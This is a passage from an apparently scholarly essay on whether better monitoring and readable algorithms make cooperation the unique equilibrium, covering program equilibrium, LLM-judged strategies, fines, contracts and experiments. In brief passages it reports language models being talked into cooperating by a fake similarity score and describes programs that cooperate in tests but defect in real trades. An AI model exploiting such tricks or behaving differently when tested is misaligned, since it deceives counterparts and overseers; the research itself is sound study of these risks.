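Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population reached full cooperation. Defection is easy to displace here because DupocBot and DefectBot both get 0 when they meet, while two copies of DupocBot get 2 each. By contrast, tit for tat in a repeated game would lose its first parcel to every defector. This result supports the weaker form of premise 4, that cooperation is the equilibrium players reach, at least where something like DupocBot is already in use.

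The researchers repeated the simulation with other libraries. When they removed CupodBot, every population still reached full cooperation. When they instead added two "troll" programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did, and most of the others were still at full defection when the simulation ended. One troll defects only against DupocBot and gives DefectBot an advantage by cooperating with it, as it does with every other program. The researchers then added two more programs that look for proofs, and every population cooperated again. One of these programs cooperates much as DupocBot does but isn't the troll's target.

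Another check concerned DupocBot's encounters with DBot and EBot, whose outcomes depend on an unsolved problem in logic: whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's equally long search will fail. The main results assume that it can't, so DupocBot defects against DBot and EBot while they cooperate. If it can, both sides cooperate, there are five groups of equilibria instead of three, and 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation.

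These percentages depend on which programs are in the library and on starting populations that contain a random share of each. Adding programs can always change the results because, as Glass notes, for any strategy there is another that recognises it and treats it differently. The trolls are simple examples, and someone who wanted to exploit a popular program could write a much more effective one.

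### Partly visible programs

Traders will often know something about each other's software without being able to read all of it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each of the eight programs it might face. A program cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is at least α, its level of caution. Transparency, t, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the program's information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits.

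The researchers blurred the programs' identities in two ways, making it hard to tell apart either programs that behave alike or programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Similar behaviour blurred | Similar code blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
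| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. At a caution of 1, programs cooperate only if they are certain about the opponent, so even slight doubt rules out full cooperation.

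When similar behaviour is blurred and caution is 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. Full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium outcome at 0.48, and the partly cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.71. Greater transparency therefore adds cooperative equilibria without removing defection, and whenever these experiments have only one equilibrium outcome, it is mutual defection.

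There is no general proof that more transparency always helps. Under the other answer to the problem in logic, very cautious programs can also have cooperative equilibria in some ranges of low transparency, separated by ranges where full cooperation is impossible. Kandori's result on better public signals needn't carry over, because a fixed program may behave differently when given more information.

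### Strategies written in English

In Glass's game, each player submits a short document in English, rather than code, describing how it would divide a sum of 60. In each round, one player, the dictator, alone decides whether to share the money equally or take it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and determines which choice the dictator's document implies. Glass assumes that extra money matters less to players the more they have, so a dictator who shares loses only about a fifth of what the recipient gains. By comparison, a trader who sends a parcel loses a third of what the other gains.

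Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Generous always shares and Selfish always takes. Three others share with recipients whose documents have a certain trait, such as appearing cooperative. Conditional cooperator shares with reciprocators, and Mirror shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. The last two depend on how the recipient treats others. Cooperation coalition takes from exploiters and from anyone who shares with them, while Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat Generous.

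Mirror scored 59.06, Cooperation coalition 59.01 and Chivalry 57.65. Generous came eighth with 48.08 and Selfish last with 40.43. Each of the six strategies below the top three is weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well against every opponent in the pool and better against at least one.

Every player using Selfish is still an equilibrium, because no strategy does better than taking against an opponent who always takes. Glass argues that this equilibrium shouldn't worry us, because an author who thought every strategy in the pool had some chance of appearing would never submit a dominated one. That is a reasonable case for expecting cooperation, but a strategy that is dominated in this pool may not be dominated in a larger one.

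The cooperative strategies also take from one another. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous for subsidising exploiters, Chivalry takes from the coalition for taking from Generous, and the coalition takes back from Chivalry. Glass modelled populations in which successful strategies spread, with strong selection and 2,000 random starting mixtures. About 80 per cent ended with the coalition established and Generous almost gone. In the rest, Chivalry survived and protected Generous. In both outcomes, nearly everyone shares, but the strategies enforce different rules.

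When Mirror meets another Mirror, each should share if the other would. Both follow their documents if they both share, but also if they both take, since each then faces a player who wouldn't share, so the documents don't settle which happens. Kalai and colleagues raise the same problem with two players who each commit to matching the other's move in a prisoner's dilemma. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments. They solve this by letting a commitment device respond only to the other player's device, so that every pair of devices has a definite outcome.

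In Glass's tournament, the language model judge chose to share. Its explanation in one example was that a reciprocal strategy is "cooperative in nature", and Glass thinks whoever writes such a document probably intends this. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, gave the same answer as the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, and none of the disagreements involved two Mirrors. The models all seem to interpret reciprocity generously, but choosing to take would be equally consistent with the documents, so the judge is selecting the equilibrium in this case.

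### Knowing only that the other is similar

Agents that can't read each other's rules may still know that they think alike, for instance because they run on the same model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, before a one-round prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at high similarity, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so in 70 per cent of its answers, and never cooperated at 100 per cent.

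Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that fits much of this behaviour. Suppose each trader believes that if they switched moves, the other trader would switch too with probability b. If both are sending, a trader who switches to keeping back expects 3(1 − b) instead of 2. If both are keeping back, a trader who switches to sending expects 2b − (1 − b) instead of 0. When b is above 1/3, the first switch lowers the trader's expected payoff and the second raises it, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in this sense, and mutual cooperation is the only symmetric one. With the payoffs they use, Kundu and colleagues find the same pattern when b is above 1/2.

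This removes defection by changing what counts as an equilibrium. Each trader has to follow evidential decision theory, treating their own choice as evidence of what the other will do. A trader who follows causal decision theory considers only what their choice can bring about, so they take the other's move as given and defect however similar the two are. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally. Kundu and colleagues present their concept mainly as a description of how models behave and don't claim to settle which approach is rational.

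The score also has to measure something relevant. The researchers told five of the models that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the meaningless score much as they did to scores based on relevant tests. A dishonest trader could therefore get some of these models to cooperate by inventing a high score.

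### Programs that aren't what they seem

A published program helps only if it is the one that makes the decision. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if they can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move they like. They prove that if both players can do this, and neither randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game when played without randomising. The traders' only equilibrium outcome is then mutual defection.

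Suppose B learns about A's program only by trying it on test trades. A can submit a program that sends the parcel in every test and keeps it in the real trade. Testing prevents this only if A's program can't distinguish a test from a real trade. Reading the source code has a similar weakness unless B can verify that A is running the code B read.

The experiments largely prevent players from misrepresenting their rules, so they do not test whether cooperation would survive if players could profit by doing so. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, the signals always depend on the program that a player actually submitted. In Glass's tournament, the judge applies each document directly, so a player cannot publish one rule and follow another.

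Even an honest program may rely on information the other side can't see, such as how much its owner values a parcel. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* notes that earlier work on program equilibrium neglected private information, and introduces devices that reveal it only under certain conditions. The paper proves another folk theorem and gives sufficient conditions for efficient outcomes. Like the other models in this literature, its model assumes the players have already fixed their commitments, so it doesn't cover owners who take turns revising algorithms that their rivals can see.

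## Conditions under which cooperation is the only equilibrium

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium even with better monitoring and readable code. Removing it requires another change to the game, such as a fine, a different order of moves or a contract between the players. Several theorems establish when such a change makes cooperation the only equilibrium outcome. With fines, the result depends heavily on who sees the monitors' findings.

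### Fines when the traders also see each other

Suppose an enforcer takes an expected fine F from a trader each time that trader keeps a parcel back. (If the AI system catches only half of all defections, the fine itself has to be twice F.) Any F above 1 outweighs the gain of 1 from keeping back. With F = 2 the payoffs of a single round become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | -1, 1 |
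| **A defects** | 1, -1 | -2, -2 |

Sending now beats keeping back by 1 in either column, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of the single round.

Cooperation is not the only equilibrium of the repeated game if the traders can see each other's moves. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the traders take turns defecting, A in odd-numbered rounds and B in even-numbered ones. A trader who sends a parcel on their turn to defect has broken the plan and must send for the next three rounds while the other defects. The turn-taking then resumes with the offender's turn to defect.

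A trader whose turn it is to defect gets 1 now, -1 in the next round, 1 in the one after and so on, a stream worth 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.53. Sending instead brings 2 at once, then three rounds at -1, then the old stream again:

2 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 0.6561 × 0.53 ≈ −0.09.

So the trader defects and pays the fine. The trader whose turn it is to send has no reason to deviate either, because keeping back would lower their payoff by 1 in that round and change nothing in later rounds. During a punishment, the trader who has to keep back would like to send, but that would start a punishment of their own, again worth −0.09, while carrying on is worth at least 0.53. The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each trader averages roughly 0 per round instead of 2, even though the enforcer sees and fines every defection.

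How large must the fine be to rule this out? Sending instead of keeping back is worth F − 1 in the current round. The most a trader could lose by it later is the difference between the best and the worst possible future. The best is 2 in every round. The worst is -1 in every round, because a trader who always sends can never get less than that. The difference is 3 per round from the next round onward, which is worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today. Both traders therefore send after every history if

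F > 1 + 3δ/(1 − δ).

The right side is 4 at a discount factor of 0.5, 28 at 0.9, and 298 at 0.99. Patience helped the traders sustain cooperation without an enforcer, but now it makes cooperation harder to guarantee, because patient traders can threaten each other with larger losses.

The bound is exact. At any fine between 1 and 28, the following plan is also an equilibrium at 0.9: both traders defect once and then cooperate forever, and if either departs from the plan, they restart it. With a fine of 28, the plan is worth −28 + 18 = −10 at the start. A trader who cooperates in the first round instead gets −1 and faces a restart, which comes to −1 − 9 = −10, so the trader gains nothing by departing from the plan. This equilibrium does little harm because cooperation begins in round two. At low fines, the traders can sustain much more wasteful plans, such as the turn-taking one.

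None of this makes the perverse plans likely, since they require both traders to expect retaliation for obeying the enforcer's rule. But some groups do expect this, such as a cartel whose members would start a price war against any firm that obeys competition law. Each firm in the cartel then weighs the fine for breaking the law against the cartel's punishment for obeying it.

### When only the enforcer sees

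Suppose that only the enforcer learns what the traders did. The parcels go to distant warehouses that report only after all trading has ended, and the fines are confidential. A's choice today cannot affect what B does tomorrow, because B won't learn of it in time. In any round, a trader who sends a parcel instead of keeping it back therefore gains F − 1 and changes nothing else. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the only equilibrium outcome, however patient the traders are.

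With the same cameras and traders, then, a fine just over 1 is enough if only the enforcer sees the results, but the fine must exceed 28 if the traders can also see each other. This is a narrow point against Brin's open-feed city, because publishing the results lets people reward and punish each other, which can support the enforcer's rule or undermine it. A real case close to the confidential version is tax, where the tax office sees everybody's returns and neighbours mostly don't see one another's.

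Errors make the gap more costly. Suppose the enforcer's AI system reports on each trader separately, flags 90 per cent of defections and wrongly flags 10 per cent of parcels sent. A fine of f then adds 0.8f to the expected cost of defecting. If the results are confidential, f must exceed 1.25, and false fines cost an honest trader about 0.125 per round. If the traders see each other's moves, f must exceed 35, and false fines cost 3.5 per round. That is more than the trade is worth, so the fine that guarantees cooperation would leave both traders worse off than if they had never traded.

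### Taking turns to move

In the standard repeated game, all players choose at the same time in each round. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) instead have two players alternate, so each move stays in place until that player's next turn. They study pure coordination games, in which both players always get the same payoff.

Suppose two traders can each use an old or a new shipping platform. They get 2 each if both use the new one, 1 each if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. With simultaneous moves, staying on the old platform forever is an equilibrium at any discount factor δ, because a trader who switches alone gets 0. With alternating moves, A can switch first, and B will see this and join in the next round because 2 is the most B can get. Switching gives A 0 for one round and 2 in every later round, while staying gives A 1 in every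 round. A therefore switches if δ > 1/2, and the only equilibrium outcome is then that both use the new platform.

B is certain to join only if both players are certain to stay afterwards. To prove that they will stay, suppose some equilibrium required A to leave the new platform, under threat of punishment for staying. The punishment would have to make A lose more than A gains by staying. But the two always get the same payoff, so B would lose just as much, and would carry out the punishment only under threat of a worse one. That second punishment would also hurt both equally, so it would need a third to enforce it. The losses would have to grow by at least a fixed amount at every step, which is impossible when payoffs have a lowest value. Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any number of players, and to random timing, so long as no two players ever move at once.

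Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2018) obtained a similar result for players who can revise their plans at random moments before a deadline. If two players agree on which outcome is best, that outcome is the only equilibrium. If their interests are opposed in a two-by-two game with two equilibria, one of the two is generally selected, and which one depends partly on how often each player can revise.

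This does not apply to the parcel game. When A keeps a parcel back, A gains and B loses, so a punishment can hurt one trader and spare or even reward the other. For games like that, Lagunoff and Matsui cite a folk theorem by Prajit Dutta, under which very patient players who alternate moves can again sustain a wide range of payoffs. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, for the same reason as with simultaneous moves. Staggered timing can move people off an inferior standard or an outdated platform, but it does not by itself make cooperation the only equilibrium when they can gain from cheating.

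### Firms that read and revise each other's algorithms

Monitoring can help make cooperation the only equilibrium when players are committed to a rule rather than a single move. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models two firms that set prices through algorithms that react to past prices. Each firm can read its rival's algorithm and gets a chance to replace its own at random moments. Salcedo concludes that such algorithms "inevitably lead to" collusion.

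A two-day example in Salcedo's slides gives the idea, here with the traders' payoffs. A's program keeps back on the first day and on the second day copies what B did on the first. B reads it. Let μ be the probability that A replaces the program before day two. If B keeps back on day one, B can expect no more than 3μ in total, since a payoff above 0 on day two is possible only if A has switched to another program. If B sends on day one and keeps back on day two, B gets at least

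−1 + 3(1 − μ) = 2 − 3μ.

That is the larger amount if μ is below 1/3, so B sends. A makes it profitable for B to go first by committing to a rule that B can read.

The full theorem concerns an endless game in continuous time. It assumes that customers arrive often and chances to revise come rarely, both relative to the interest rate. Under these conditions, once both firms have had at least one chance to revise, their joint profits are very probably close to a monopolist's in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

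Rohit Lamba and Sergey Zhuk developed a simpler version in *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) that makes it easier to see which assumptions the result depends on. Applied to the traders, it allows four programs: always send, never send, copy the other's move, or do the opposite. Programs respond to each other almost instantly, so only the moves they settle into affect payoffs. Suppose A's program never sends and B can now revise. If B also installs "never send", both get 0. If B installs the copying program instead, both still get 0 for the moment, so B loses nothing by switching. But when A next revises, A's best reply is to cooperate, because B's program will send if A sends. B therefore has good reason to install the copying program, and mutual "never send" doesn't last.

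The argument holds only if B's program is readable and stays in place long enough for A to profit from responding to it. Players must also revise their programs one at a time. If they fix their rules simultaneously, the many equilibria of program equilibrium return. In a pricing game where sellers commit to complete rules at the start, *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) finds that every price level from 2 to 10 can be a symmetric equilibrium. The argument also depends on who chooses the first moves, because two copying programs that face each other could settle into always sending or never sending, much like the two Mirrors in Glass's tournament. Lamba and Zhuk let whoever revised last choose the first few moves, and that player steers both programs to cooperation.

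Then there is the matter of how rarely the players revise. In the usual repeated game, players who care little about the future defect. Here they cooperate, because the other side's program responds within the period they do care about. In the published paper's supplement, Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, prove that collusion is the only subgame-perfect outcome if revisions are rare enough, and they give an explicit bound. For the traders' payoffs, the bound requires

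β = μ/(μ + r) < 1/9,

where μ is now the yearly rate of revisions and r the interest rate. At 5 per cent interest, each trader would have to revise less than once in 160 years on average. The bound is sufficient and not necessary. In a computed example with somewhat different payoffs, collusion was still the only outcome at a β of 0.4, but that also means one revision in 30 years. With five revisions a year, β is about 0.99, and a wide range of outcomes becomes possible again, including permanent competition.

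Lamba and Zhuk get a stronger result by restricting what the players may respond to. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, a player who revises considers only the rival's current program, not the history behind it. With the traders' payoffs, every such equilibrium ends in permanent cooperation, however often the players revise. Lamba and Zhuk defend the restriction by arguing that the other equilibria need implausibly intricate beliefs. In the one they computed to support permanent competition, a single deviation sets off a long, irregular sequence of programs. This is a fair argument about which equilibria to expect, but it doesn't prove that only one exists. With more than two prices, even the restricted game has equilibria with unequal profits. The theorem then guarantees only that at least one seller eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more, and that neither earns less than under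 competition.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues object that Salcedo's claim depends crucially on algorithms that can decode rivals which "in the meantime stay unchanged", and they call its practical relevance controversial. The objection is strongest for firms that can secretly update their software every day, and weaker for those that deliberately lock and publish it. In either case, the players who reliably cooperate in this model are sellers, and their cooperation raises prices for customers.

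### Paying a team so that nobody shirks

An employer who wants a team to work faces a similar problem. Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021), in *Monitoring Teams*, suppose that each worker privately decides whether to work or shirk. In their model, the employer can check only whether all the tasks in a group succeeded, and pays bonuses when they did.

Suppose an employer has two workers, each with one task. Working costs a worker 1 and raises the chance that their task succeeds from 40 to 80 per cent. If the employer promises each worker 3.125 when both tasks succeed, a worker whose colleague works gets 0.64 × 3.125 − 1 = 1 by working and 0.32 × 3.125 = 1 by shirking. With a slightly larger bonus, each prefers to work if the other does, so both working is an equilibrium. But if the colleague shirks, working yields about 0 and shirking about 0.5, so both shirking is also an equilibrium.

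To remove the equilibrium in which both workers shirk, the employer has to raise one worker's bonus to 6.25. That worker will then work even if the other shirks. The other, knowing this, will work for 3.125. The expected wage bill in the example rises from 4 to 6. Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) analysed the case with a single group and found that identical workers must receive different rewards if the employer wants to be sure that they all work.

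If the employer can check each task separately, a bonus of 2.5 for one's own success is enough, and it works whatever the colleague does. The bill is back to 4. With four workers the differences are much larger:

| What the employer can check | Cost if working is one equilibrium | Cost if it is the only one |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all four tasks succeeded | 8 | 30 |
| One group of three and one worker alone | 8 | 16 |
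| Two pairs | 8 | 12 |
| Each task separately | 8 | 8 |

The middle column never changes, so in this model an employer who trusts the workers to settle on the good equilibrium gains nothing from finer monitoring. Halac and colleagues trace this result to Bengt Holmström's work in 1982. Finer monitoring helps only by ruling out the bad equilibrium, or at least making it cheap to rule out, which makes this the best case for the optimists' premise 4. It does so by letting the employer pay workers for what they did themselves, so that nobody has to guess what the others will do.

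The uniqueness is also robust, because it doesn't require workers to have correct expectations about one another. They only need to be rational and know this of each other. One worker's best choice is to work whatever the others do, the next worker's best choice follows from that, and so on. When some workers find effort more burdensome than others, Halac and colleagues find that the employer does best with equal-sized groups that each mix both types. The workers who find effort less burdensome receive larger markups, because making them certain to work costs the employer less.

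All this happens in a single encounter. Workers who share a shop floor for years can see each other and punish a colleague who works too hard. This is the same problem as the traders' turn-taking. Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, show that workers seeing each other can also help the employer, because monitoring by colleagues can replace monitoring by the employer when the workers' efforts complement each other.

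### Contracts between the players

The fine of 28 was so large because it went to the enforcer. A trader who sent a parcel and got nothing back therefore still ended the round with -1, and the threat of many such rounds could force a trader to defect. A contract could instead make any trader who withholds a parcel pay the other trader damages of 3. If both withhold their parcels, the payments cancel.

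A trader who always sends now gets 2 in every round whatever the other does, either from a normal exchange or from a loss of 1 plus 3 in damages. So neither trader can average less than 2 in any equilibrium. Together they can make at most 4, and only when both send, so both send in every round, at any discount factor and with all actions visible. Damages of 3 rule out every other equilibrium, which a fine of 28 cannot do, because a trader who is compensated can't be punished for cooperating.

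AI monitoring could supply the evidence such contracts need, and Krier's negotiating agents could write them. But the traders still have to agree to one. If both decide at the same time whether to sign, and the contract binds only when both have signed, then it is an equilibrium for neither to sign, since one signature alone has no effect.

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a contract that the others accept or reject. They prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal if the agents can observe the whole state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough. Suppose two traders, A and B, meet once, and each gains 2 if both send their parcels. Without a contract both get 0, so B will accept anything better, and A will propose a contract that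 makes the total as large as possible in order to take most of it. For example, A could ask B to pay 1.9 if both send, with damages of 5 from a trader who keeps their parcel while the other sends. Both then send, and A gets 3.9 while B gets 0.1. Cooperation is certain, but the split of the gains depends on who proposes the contract.

In the model in Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), every player can make binding promises to pay the others, depending on how everybody acts, and nobody can refuse a promise. Jackson and Wilkie found that the outcome isn't always efficient, even when the players know everything about the game and contracts cost nothing, because a player can use promises to exploit somebody as well as to cooperate. Suppose defecting on a cooperator paid 4 instead of 3. A could promise B slightly more than 1 for sending, and also promise B a large sum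 if A sends, which assures everybody that A will keep back. B would send for the payment, and A would end up with almost 3. B has the same option, so mutual cooperation would have to give each of them almost 3, but it yields only 4 in total. With the standing payoffs, the same promises would leave A with almost 2, no more than cooperation does, so the problem doesn't arise.

Whether contracts make cooperation the only equilibrium depends on details such as who proposes the contract and who may refuse it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, call contracts "design sensitive" for this reason and note that only some variants exclude inefficient payoffs. Their general theorem, which covers repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, shows that better outcomes than the original equilibrium are possible, but not that they are the only ones.

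### One patient player with a reputation

Many dealings are between a firm that stays in business and customers who buy once. Fudenberg and Levine, in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), proved that such a firm gets a good payoff in every equilibrium if customers see its whole record and think there is some chance, however small, that it is a type that always behaves in one particular way.

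Suppose that each round a seller decides whether to pack honestly while a new customer decides whether to order, neither knowing the other's choice. An honest sale gives each of them 2. If the seller cheats on an order, the seller gets 3 and the customer gets -1. If the customer doesn't order, both get 0. When everyone is certain that the seller is calculating, it is an equilibrium for the seller to cheat every round and for customers never to order, just as permanent defection is an equilibrium between the traders.

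Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that this seller is simply honest. A customer refuses to order only if they think the chance of honest packing is at most 1/3. If the seller then packs honestly anyway, the next customer's belief in the honest type is at least three times as high, by Bayes' rule. Four such refusals raise it from 1 per cent to at least 3, 9, 27 and then 81 per cent, after which no customer refuses. A calculating seller can always imitate the honest type, and therefore averages at least 2δ⁴ in every equilibrium, which is 1.31 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.92 at 0.99.

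As discussed earlier, doubt about the other player's type can restore cooperation in games with a known end, but that result depends on which type the theorist chooses. Fudenberg and Levine's bound holds whatever other types the customers consider possible, as long as they also consider the honest type possible.

Good monitoring helps here because customers must learn how the seller packed even in rounds when nobody ordered. Otherwise, a seller whom nobody trusts cannot build a record. Cameras in the packing room would provide that information. But the theorem assumes one patient player facing opponents who care only about the current round. A patient opponent might refuse to deal even with a seller who is probably honest, because of what it expects to happen later. The theorem also does not help in the parcel game. A trader who meets A only once does better by keeping back, even if A is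 certain to send, so A would get -1 per round from a perfect reputation for cooperating.

### Who makes the enforcer act

The results on fines assume that the enforcer fines every defection. But punishing people reduces the enforcer's immediate payoff, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, examine why an enforcer would do it anyway. In their model, enforcers benefit from the cooperation of the people they police. If an enforcer lets a defection pass, everybody stops cooperating, so enforcers punish defections to avoid losing that benefit.

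Suppose the traders' enforcer earns a salary of 0.2 in every round in which both parcels arrive, and imposing a fine costs the enforcer 1. Failing to fine a defector would end the salary for good, a loss worth 0.2δ/(1 − δ), or 1.8 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the enforcer imposes the fine. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when enforcers are effective enough, cooperation is highest if they punish a defector once and harshly, and everybody then goes back to cooperating at once. Adding a boycott by the other members would weaken this arrangement. If the traders also stopped trading for ten rounds after each defection, the enforcer's future salary would be worth only about 0.63, less than the cost of the fine, so the enforcer would not impose it.

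Enforcement can work this well, but there is also an equilibrium in which the traders never send and the enforcer never fines. An enforcer who did fine somebody would pay 1 without changing anyone's expectations, so there is no reason to start. The traders expect no fines, so they have no reason to send. This remains an equilibrium however large the prescribed fine is. A fine of 28, or even 1,000, makes cooperation the unique equilibrium only if the enforcer is certain to impose it, and that certainty depends on a repeated game that itself has several equilibria.

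The enforcer's source of income also matters. In the turn-taking equilibrium with F = 2, someone pays a fine in every round. An enforcer who keeps the fines earns 1 per round after costs, five times the salary from full cooperation, and would have good reason to leave the fine at 2.

Software could impose the fines automatically, which would remove the cost of punishing and the reluctance to do it. But whoever decides whether the software stays on and whose defections it counts would then be the enforcer.

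Controlling the enforcer also conflicts with the confidential monitoring that made small fines sufficient. The threat of collapse works only if the traders can see whether the enforcer acts. But if B can see the fine, B learns that A defected and can respond, which brings back the equilibria that secrecy had removed. The enforcer could report to a superior instead of to the public. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider such hierarchies, in which higher-level enforcers discipline lower-level ones, and the community's willingness to withdraw its cooperation still disciplines the enforcer at the top.

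## Which equilibrium people and AI systems reach

Optimists can accept that permanent defection is an equilibrium and still argue that hardly anyone will end up there. Two traders who see each other's moves and expect to keep meeting can gain a lot from cooperating, and each risks at most one parcel by trying it. Cooperation would then prevail because it is the equilibrium players reach, which is the weaker form of premise 4. Experiments support this argument when players are patient and the gains from cooperation are large. But many people and AI systems defect under perfect monitoring when they could have cooperated, and their expectations of each other often matter more than how well they see each other.

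### How much trust the first parcel takes

Suppose each trader picks either the trigger strategy or permanent defection, and monitoring is perfect. Trader A thinks B will pick the trigger strategy with probability x. If A picks it too, A gets 2/(1 − δ) from a B who cooperates and −1 from a B who defects, because A sends one parcel and then stops. If A always defects, A gets 3 from a B who starts by cooperating and 0 from a B who defects. The trigger strategy is at least as good for A if

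2x/(1 − δ) − (1 − x) ≥ 3x, which means x ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At a discount factor of 0.9, A should send the first parcel even if B will probably defect, as long as B has at least a 5.6 per cent chance of cooperating. Compared with permanent defection, the trigger strategy leaves A 1 worse off if B defects and 17 better off if B cooperates (20 instead of 3).

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the range of starting beliefs or populations from which play moves towards it. For permanent defection, the basin here is every belief below 5.6 per cent, since those beliefs make defection A's best choice. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to pick either strategy. For the traders, cooperation is an equilibrium at discount factors of 1/3 or higher, but it is risk dominant only at 1/2 or higher.

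The noisy alarm makes cooperating riskier. False alarms cut short the gains from cooperation, and when the alarm misses a defection, the cooperating trader loses another parcel.

| Monitoring | Trust needed at 0.9 | Trust needed at 0.6 | Cooperation is risk dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm wrong 10% of the time | 13% | 48% | 0.59 |
| Alarm wrong 1% of the time | 6.2% | 35% | 0.51 |
| No errors | 5.6% | 33% | 0.50 |

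Better monitoring therefore strengthens the optimists' case, especially when the traders aren't very patient. When their patience is 0.6, removing monitoring errors lowers the trust needed from nearly one in two to one in three. But no monitoring system can lower it to zero, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium.

The calculation also leaves out every other strategy, including plans in which one trader sends far more parcels than the other. It may help predict whether the traders will cooperate, but not which of them the arrangement will favor.

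### What people learn over dozens of games

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested these ideas on 266 students at New York University. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. Partners saw each other's moves without error. After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability of 1/2 or 3/4. Mutual cooperation paid each player 32, 40 or 48 points, and mutual defection paid each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12.

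The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round of a game, averaged over all their games. The trust needed is the chance of meeting a cooperator at which the trigger strategy does as well as permanent defection.

| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Trust needed | Students who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | no amount is enough | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% |
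| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in every row except the top one, yet the share of students who cooperated ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31 per cent of opening moves in the earliest games to 22 per cent after more than a hundred rounds. It rose from 47 to 71 per cent where it was risk dominant, though three of those nine sessions had less cooperation in their last game than in their first.

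Chance encounters also affected whether students cooperated. Students whose last partner had opened with cooperation were more likely to open that way with their next partner. The increase was 34 percentage points in the treatment where the game had a 3/4 chance of continuing and cooperation earned 40 points. Students also became more willing to cooperate after a long game than after a short one, although the length was random. A few lucky early meetings can therefore make one group more cooperative than another under the same rules and perfect monitoring.

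Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, later pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. By the seventh game, 56 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 16 per cent when it was not. Dal Bó and Fréchette reject the common assumption that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

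The survey also gives estimates for the traders' own game. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had used the same prisoner's dilemma, with rescaled payoffs, in an experiment in 1978. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate how often people would open with cooperation in it:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
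| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The bottom row supports the optimists' view, since about four in five experienced players would start by cooperating. But the remaining fifth would defect, even though about a 6 per cent chance of meeting a cooperator is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in that game. These figures come from a statistical model fitted to many different games. In the 1978 experiment, only 36 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation at 0.895, though they played a single game in each treatment and faced a programmed opponent.

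### When the signals improve

All those experiments used perfect monitoring and varied the payoffs or the chance that the game would continue. Others have varied the monitoring. Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette found in 2009 that people cooperated more when a noisy public signal became more accurate, as the optimists would expect.

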